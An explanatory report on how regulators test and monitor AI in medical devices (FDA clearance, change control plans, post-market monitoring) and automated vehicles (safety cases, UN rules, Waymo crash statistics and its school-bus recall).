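Because 510(k) compares a new device with an earlier one, called its predicate, small losses can add up. Suppose the first device of its kind finds 92 per cent of brain bleeds, and each successor may be up to two percentage points worse than the device before it. The fifth successor could find only 82 per cent, although every step looked acceptable. A fixed minimum detection rate for that type of device would prevent this.

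Some medical software needs no clearance. Congress has excluded administrative tools, wellness apps and some software that makes recommendations to professionals, if those professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Makers have asked for more exemptions, but in April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain software from part of the 510(k) process (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

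### Why updates are a problem

Under its rules, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. That assumption suits an artificial hip better than a neural network. A network can become less accurate through drift even if the maker doesn't change it, and once the maker retrains it, the FDA's test evidence is for a version that is no longer sold.

As of November 2024 the FDA, like the aviation regulators, had approved no device that keeps learning in use, according to the Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet. Makers sell a fixed version and replace it from time to time. A change that affects safety or performance generally needs a new submission, which gives makers a reason to delay even useful updates.

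The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. A device maker uses the plan to describe future changes when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

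### A change control plan for a brain-scan tool

A hypothetical tool examines CT scans of the head and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The maker trained it on images from two brands of scanner. On those brands it flags 93.5 per cent of scans with bleeding, but on a third brand, which hospitals have begun to buy, it flags only 84 per cent. The maker foresaw this kind of problem and included a plan for it in its original application.

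The plan first describes the modification, which is to retrain the network on scans from named new scanner models. The intended use, image type and network design stay the same. The plan excludes versions that detect tumours, examine children or remove scans from the queue, which would need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance has a flowchart for deciding when a change falls outside a plan.

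The test protocol comes next. The maker will collect new training scans from at least ten hospitals and test scans from other hospitals, and three radiologists will label the test scans without seeing the tool's answers. Engineers may not look at the test scans during training. The protocol also fixes the acceptance limits in advance, because a maker that sees the results first can choose limits that its product happens to meet.

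| Test | Limit for release | Result of the retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| New scanners, 600 scans with bleeding | Flags at least 90%, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 93.0% (90.7 to 94.8%): pass |
| New scanners, 1,000 scans without bleeding | Leaves at least 88% unflagged, at the lower end of the interval | 92.0% (90.2 to 93.5%): pass |
| Old scanners, 600 scans with bleeding | Flags at most 12 fewer than the current version | 543 against 561, or 18 fewer: fail |
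| Old scanners, 1,000 scans without bleeding | At most 20 more false flags than the current version | 5 more: pass |

The third result blocks the release. On the old scanners, the retrained version found 8 bleeds that the current version had missed, but missed 26 that the current version had found, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Across all 1,200 scans with bleeding, however, the retrained version flagged 91.8 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for the current version. A plan with only an overall limit would therefore have let the maker release a version that was worse for hospitals with the old scanners.

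The maker should have anticipated this in the impact assessment. This part of the plan lists what each change could improve or damage, including the combined effect of several changes, and links each risk to a test. Here, the network could adapt to the new scanners and perform worse on the old ones, so the protocol tests both.

The maker can now add more scans from the old brands, retrain and try again with fresh test images. It could also keep the current version for the old scanners and use the new one only for the third brand, but the original plan would have to allow for two versions. If a later attempt passes, the maker updates the instructions, tells the hospitals what has changed and keeps the previous version ready in case the new one does badly in use.

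Like a chain of predicates, the limit on lost detections allows small losses to accumulate. If each update may lose two points relative to the previous version, five updates could lose ten in total. The plan should therefore compare every update with both the current version and the one the FDA originally authorised.

### What reviews of cleared devices have found

A plan like this one depends on good tests, and the public record of testing is limited. Windecker and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that none had been done for another 218. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 were randomised. Only 145 gave results by sex and 117 by age group. A summary can leave out a study that the FDA saw, so these figures are better evidence of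 what a hospital can check before buying a device than of what testing the manufacturers did.

Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some faults were there from the start and that better testing might have found them. The share is probably inflated, though, because many devices on the list were too new to have had a late recall. Recalls were also more common among devices without clinical validation, but we can't tell from the study whether the missing validation caused them. In the United States, a recall often means correcting the software while the product stays on sale.

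Hospitals' and manufacturers' reports of harm reveal even less. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe. The system works best when a device visibly breaks, such as a pump that stops, because a nurse can see the fault and report it. If the brain-scan tool leaves a bleed at the bottom of the queue, the hospital sees a late diagnosis, which also happens without AI, and may never connect it with the software. A lack of reports therefore can't show that a device works well.

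### How monitoring could detect a decline

Monitoring has to measure performance directly, which requires finding out which patients had the disease. This is easy for the brain-scan tool because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with bleeding a month. The tool should miss about seven of them at a sensitivity of 93 per cent, and would miss about 15 if its sensitivity fell to 85 per cent. An alarm set at 13 misses in a month would give a false alarm about once in four years, and would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the decline in its first month. A hospital with ten such patients a month would need ten months to collect the same evidence.

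The more a product replaces the doctor's work, the less outcome data ordinary care provides without extra checks. If the tool decides which scans a radiologist doesn't need to read, for example, nobody learns about its misses unless someone checks a sample of the scans it cleared. If 5 per cent of all patients have a bleed and the tool correctly clears 92 per cent of the others, a sample of 1,000 cleared scans will contain about four missed bleeds at a sensitivity of 93 per cent, and eight or nine at 85 per cent. Chance could easily hide that difference, so the hospital would have to check several thousand scans.

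Even when a doctor reads every scan, the record may overstate the tool's accuracy. Earlier trials found that doctors often follow wrong advice, so a radiologist who trusts the tool may overlook a bleed that it missed. To catch such errors, someone has to read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output.

### The FDA's unfinished rules

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Its plan for fiscal 2026 listed the final version as a lower priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI devices.

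In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with comments due that December. Congress separately ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the question as still disputed, with some people wanting new powers and others believing that the existing rules are flexible enough.

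### Generative devices

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The agency had given a few products, including tools that draft chest X-ray reports, "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't allow them to be sold. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

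On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such products. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposal to grade risk on two scales. The first is what the product does, which ranges from giving information to directing a decision, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale assumes that supervision makes harm less likely, which depends on how many errors the supervisor catches.

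The paper compares approval with the way doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then check it in clinical conditions, for example by running it silently alongside normal care, having clinicians judge its answers, or using actors as patients. The supplier of the underlying language model could also choose to give the FDA confidential information about the model in a "master file", similar to those the FDA already uses for drug ingredients.

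Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should derive its acceptance limits, which should be done before choosing tests. The maker of the brain-scan tool can count missed bleeds, but the maker of a tool that drafts X-ray reports first has to decide which errors matter. Clumsy wording may do no harm, while leaving out a collapsed lung could kill the patient. A maker could set a limit of one draft in 1,000 that omits an urgent finding. It could show that it meets this limit by testing 3,000 independent drafts of reports on patients with such findings and finding no omissions.

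The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has allowed for this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That caution is sensible where outcomes are slow to appear or hard to observe. In the hospital with 100 bleeds a month, a drop in sensitivity from 93 to 85 per cent means eight extra misses a month, or 24 if monitoring takes three months to detect the drop. The trade makes more sense for a product whose errors are mild and quickly visible.

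None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether carrying out its ideas would require new legal powers. The paper received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Europe, Britain and the new ISO guidance

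The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification" and so don't require a new assessment. In 2023 Britain's regulator, the MHRA, agreed joint principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that MHRA and FDA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI in October 2026.

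Medical device makers in many countries manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. A technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, will explain how to apply it to machine learning. Voting on the final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), closed on 21 May 2026. The draft adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and excludes large language models and other generative AI, so makers of these products, which are the hardest to test, have to wait for other guidance.

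The rest of its advice is useful. Manufacturers should set acceptance criteria when they first develop the concept, so that test results can't influence the criteria. They should plan when to retrain a model and how to restore an earlier version, and they should practice restoring it. To look for bias, they can change only the age or sex in a patient's record and see whether the diagnosis changes. They should also plan for "silent" failures, which give the user no warning.

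The draft recommends judging a risk by severity alone when the maker can't estimate how likely the harm is. For the brain-scan tool, this means treating a missed bleed as a serious risk even if nobody has yet recorded one. The rule is cautious, but it doesn't set a limit on how many missed bleeds are acceptable.

### Who is responsible for monitoring

Critics of the move towards monitoring doubt that anyone will do it properly. Makers know their models but usually can't see what happened to the patients. That information is in hospital records, and hospitals often lack the staff and statistical skill to use them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic hospitals examine their AI tools closely, but that it is unclear who is responsible for keeping performance from declining. Owens thinks vendors should do this and says they don't always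 do so.

The FDA's advisers have disagreed about whether the agency, the makers or the health systems that use generative devices should be responsible for them, according to RAPS. In comments on the discussion paper, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an interest in this outcome because it would also shift cost and blame away from them.

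The ISO draft gives the maker the main role in monitoring. If monitoring is necessary for safety, the risk management plan has to specify how the maker will do it and which data it will collect. But the maker decides whether monitoring is necessary, and the draft can't oblige a hospital to hand over its records.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating the standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for falling performance. Repeated tests are the cheapest of these and can reveal that a supplier has changed the underlying model. They can't detect changes in the patients or equipment, because a fixed brain-scan model will get the same score on the same test images every year, however badly it does on a hospital's new scanners. Only recent cases from the places that use the product can reveal that kind of failure.

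The providers are right that the maker should be answerable for the result, since only the maker can pool data from many hospitals and correct the model. But it needs the hospitals' help. It could work for hospitals to supply a random sample of cases with confirmed diagnoses, while the maker pays for the checking, publishes the results for each type of scanner and withdraws any version that falls below the limits in its plan. Small hospitals could contribute a few cases each. For a tool that clears scans without a radiologist, the sample would have to be much larger, and the maker should have to show before authorisation that enough hospitals have agreed to provide it.

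## Road vehicles: safety cases, crash reports and recalls

Carmakers in the United States don't need federal approval before selling a car, whereas the FDA has to authorise most medical devices with AI before they go on sale. A carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, such as the one on stopping distance, and starts selling them. NHTSA can buy cars and test them, and if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, it can investigate and order a recall. The federal standards cover brakes, lights and seat belts but almost none of the decisions a driver makes. In May 2026 the US still had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2026), though some states, such as California, require permits.

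The EU and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type and the maker's evidence before the first sale. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. Type approval can catch a fault before it endangers anyone, but only if the authority knows what to look for. The US system lets makers release products sooner and regulators learn from real use, but it exposes other road users to the risk of undiscovered faults.

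### Why a track test says little about a learned driver

Type approval works well for brakes. Testers brake from a set speed on a dry, level track and measure the stopping distance. Engineers can then use the laws of friction to estimate the stopping distance on a wet hill. No such law connects a neural network's response to one pedestrian with its response to another. A car that stops for a dummy in a dark coat at noon may fail to detect a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

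A track programme also contains few runs. If a car passes 20 runs drawn at random from the situations it will meet, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of them (with 95 per cent confidence). A fixed programme is weaker evidence, because the maker knows the runs in advance and can train the car until it passes. Regulators could vary the runs and keep them secret, but even 300 passes would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Track tests remain useful for checking that the brakes and steering respond correctly to the software, and for comparing the real car with its simulated version.

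### A safety case for a robotaxi

Regulators have therefore turned to the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Two documents help car makers write a safety case. UL 4600 covers the whole automated product but sets no maximum crash rate. The National Academies committee describes UL 4600 safety cases as detailed and evolving records of design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI inside a road vehicle and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Makers who follow it have to derive safety requirements for the AI, control the quality of its data, and argue that its remaining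 errors are acceptable.

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph and never in snow. Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. The company might support this with five smaller claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people in time to stop | Error rates in 20,000 recorded encounters, by light and weather | Future pedestrians resemble the recorded ones |
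| It behaves safely in every foreseeable situation | 2,000 scenarios in simulation, with a sample repeated on a track | The list is complete, and simulated sensors fail where real ones do |
| It recognises snow and other excluded conditions, and stops safely | Staged tests, including tests with disabled sensors | The detector also works in conditions nobody staged |
| It has fewer than one injury crash per million miles | 5 million miles with a safety driver and no injury crash | The car would have done as well alone |
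| The company finds and corrects new faults | Audits, incident records and practice recalls | Staff report bad news and managers act on it |

The company can check some of these assumptions by replaying each moment when the safety driver took over to simulate what the car would have done, and by comparing simulated and real sensor data from the same street. It can't check that its list of situations is complete. Lee and colleagues explain that safety cases for AI depend more on statistics and on comparison with an existing system than safety cases for aircraft or railways do.

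The company can at least estimate how often its cars will meet something new. Suppose the test fleet recorded 50 kinds of unusual situation exactly once in its 5 million miles. A statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the rate of encounters with kinds not yet seen:

kinds seen exactly once / miles driven = 50 / 5,000,000

This is ten per million miles. If one such encounter in 1,000 injured someone, the unknown situations would add a negligible 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, but if one in ten did, they would add one, which is the entire allowance. Nobody can measure this share before release, because the situations haven't happened yet. The estimate also depends on unknown situations continuing to appear at the same rate, which a new type of scooter or a power cut could change.

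### The UN regulation

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions with the same technical basis. The UN Regulation binds the type-approval countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can each decide how to use.

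The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States has not committed to using the template. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with American standards, and explained that a country can decline to adopt the final text by giving its reasons in writing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

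Both UN texts apply to systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. The maker needs an audited safety management system and a safety case that an authority or assessor reviews. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. Each vehicle must record safety data, and the maker must monitor the fleet and report serious events. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-fail tests.

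The rules set the general level of safety at that of a competent and careful human driver. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, without favouring any one approach. One manufacturer might use a statistical model of attentive drivers and another expert judgement, so their cars could have to meet quite different standards. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a lenient reading by one authority would also affect roads in other countries.

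### What Waymo's mileage shows

Crash records can be used to check a safety case's predictions about how a fleet will perform. Waymo publishes the largest set of crash figures. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts of serious, injury and airbag crashes below are calculated from its published rates. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact.

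| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% (83 to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% (77 to 86%) |
| Injured pedestrian | 6 | 81 | 93% (84 to 97%) |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 56 | 84% (70 to 93%) |

A September update extended Waymo's record to 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

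The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 206 airbag crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 11. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 48 for human drivers and 28 for Waymo. Many of the 28 may be cases where someone else hit the Waymo, which a better robotaxi can't always prevent.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the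 same reduction as in Waymo's analysis. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

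### The choice of human benchmark

Much of the variation in Waymo's results comes from differences in human crash rates between cities. Its cars had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.70 in San Francisco. The human benchmark was 2.03 in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco, so the reduction was 72 per cent in Phoenix and 90 per cent in San Francisco. A national average would therefore be a poor benchmark for either city. Waymo uses local police records, excludes freeway crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

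It also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32 per cent that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.91 to about 2.66 per million miles, and the reduction shrinks from 82 to 73 per cent. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But airbag deployments, which depend much less on the number of passengers, fell by the same 82 per cent, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

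The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for estimating how many crashes the robotaxis prevent, but it doesn't represent the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver in reconstructed conflicts, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's crash rate may still be well below that of drivers who are neither impaired nor inattentive. If impaired and inattentive people drove a tenth of all miles and caused half of the injury crashes, everyone else would have about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.71 would be 67 per cent lower.

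The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes and serious crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. It doesn't cover freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, or snow, which is rare in all five areas. It also doesn't cover other companies' cars, and because it combines results from many software versions, it can't show that the latest one is equally good.

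### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human fatality rate counts deaths regardless of which driver was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

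The national fatality rate is also the wrong benchmark, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's comparison doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. Even at the national rate, human drivers would have only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. The mileage therefore doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But a rare software fault could kill several people at once without first causing a series of lesser injuries, and the record so far can't rule that out.

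### How NHTSA learns about crashes

Most of what outsiders know about these crashes comes from a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and some crashes involving driver assistance that a person has to supervise. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they don't have to report a crash that caused only minor damage unless the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA (2026) describes the changes as reducing burdens and focusing on safety-critical information. The agency says it asked for comments in March on continuing the reports for three more years, received fourteen, and then sought approval from the White House budget office.

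The new threshold makes it hard to compare counts of minor crashes from before and after the change, but it has little effect on counts of crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. A bigger problem is that researchers also need each fleet's mileage. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. Its researchers had to review crash descriptions manually to decide which crashes a person would have reported, and they warn that this won't be practical as fleets grow.

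The order also covers only crashes, so a dangerous manoeuvre that doesn't cause one can go unreported. Such manoeuvres led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle stopping beside such a bus and then driving around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded more cases, and by late November the school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Some happened after Waymo told the district it had changed the software.

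In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 cars. The company owned the fleet and had already installed the software update in November, so no cars had to go to a garage. Waymo cars in Austin continued to pass stopped buses illegally after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

Under self-certification, nobody had to approve the cars' response to school buses before they drove past schools, or test the repair before Waymo installed it. Such a test would have been feasible. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation, which it could stage with borrowed buses on varied streets and in varied light. Waiting for evidence from the road is slower, and a summer without violations would not show that the repair works, because schools are closed then.

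Type approval might not have caught the fault either. An assessor would probably have found school buses on the maker's list of scenarios, along with simulated runs in which the car stopped. The assessor would have found the error only if they had asked for enough variety in those runs, such as a bus at an angle or one whose lights began to flash as the car drew level.

### Whether a better average is enough

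Some people would accept automated cars as soon as they do less harm on average than human drivers. Their main argument is that delay leads to more injuries. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.2 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars. If a regulator took Waymo's cars off the road until they responded perfectly to school buses, and people drove the next 10 million miles instead, there would be about 32 more injury crashes.

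Others also demand that the cars create no unreasonable new risk for any group and behave safely in every foreseeable situation. EU law is close to this position. The European Commission's rules for type approval require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users in the relevant scenarios, throughout its life. An average can't show this. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 95 adults and 5 children a year, and robotaxis replacing them would injure 40 adults and 10 children. Total injuries would fall by half, but twice as many children would be injured.

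Waymo's results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell at least as much as injuries overall. But the published tables don't separate children from adults or show results for people in wheelchairs. Collecting enough crash data for a reliable comparison could take many years for small groups, so a regulator who required statistical proof for every group before release would in effect ban the cars.

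The history of airbags suggests how to combine the two positions. In the 1990s airbags saved many more people than they killed, but those they killed were often children and short adults. US regulators kept airbags compulsory because of the overall benefit, and required makers to redesign them because the risk to those groups was avoidable. NHTSA's response to the cars that illegally passed school buses follows the same logic. It treated the illegal passes as a safety matter although the fleet's average safety record was good, and it let the cars keep driving during the repair.

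A fleet's better average safety record is a good reason to allow it on the road, but it only weakly excuses a fault that the maker can reproduce and correct. The argument that delay would forgo safety benefits applies only if correcting the fault means withdrawing the cars. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until the update had passed a staged test. It would have lost some fares but kept nearly all of the safety benefit.
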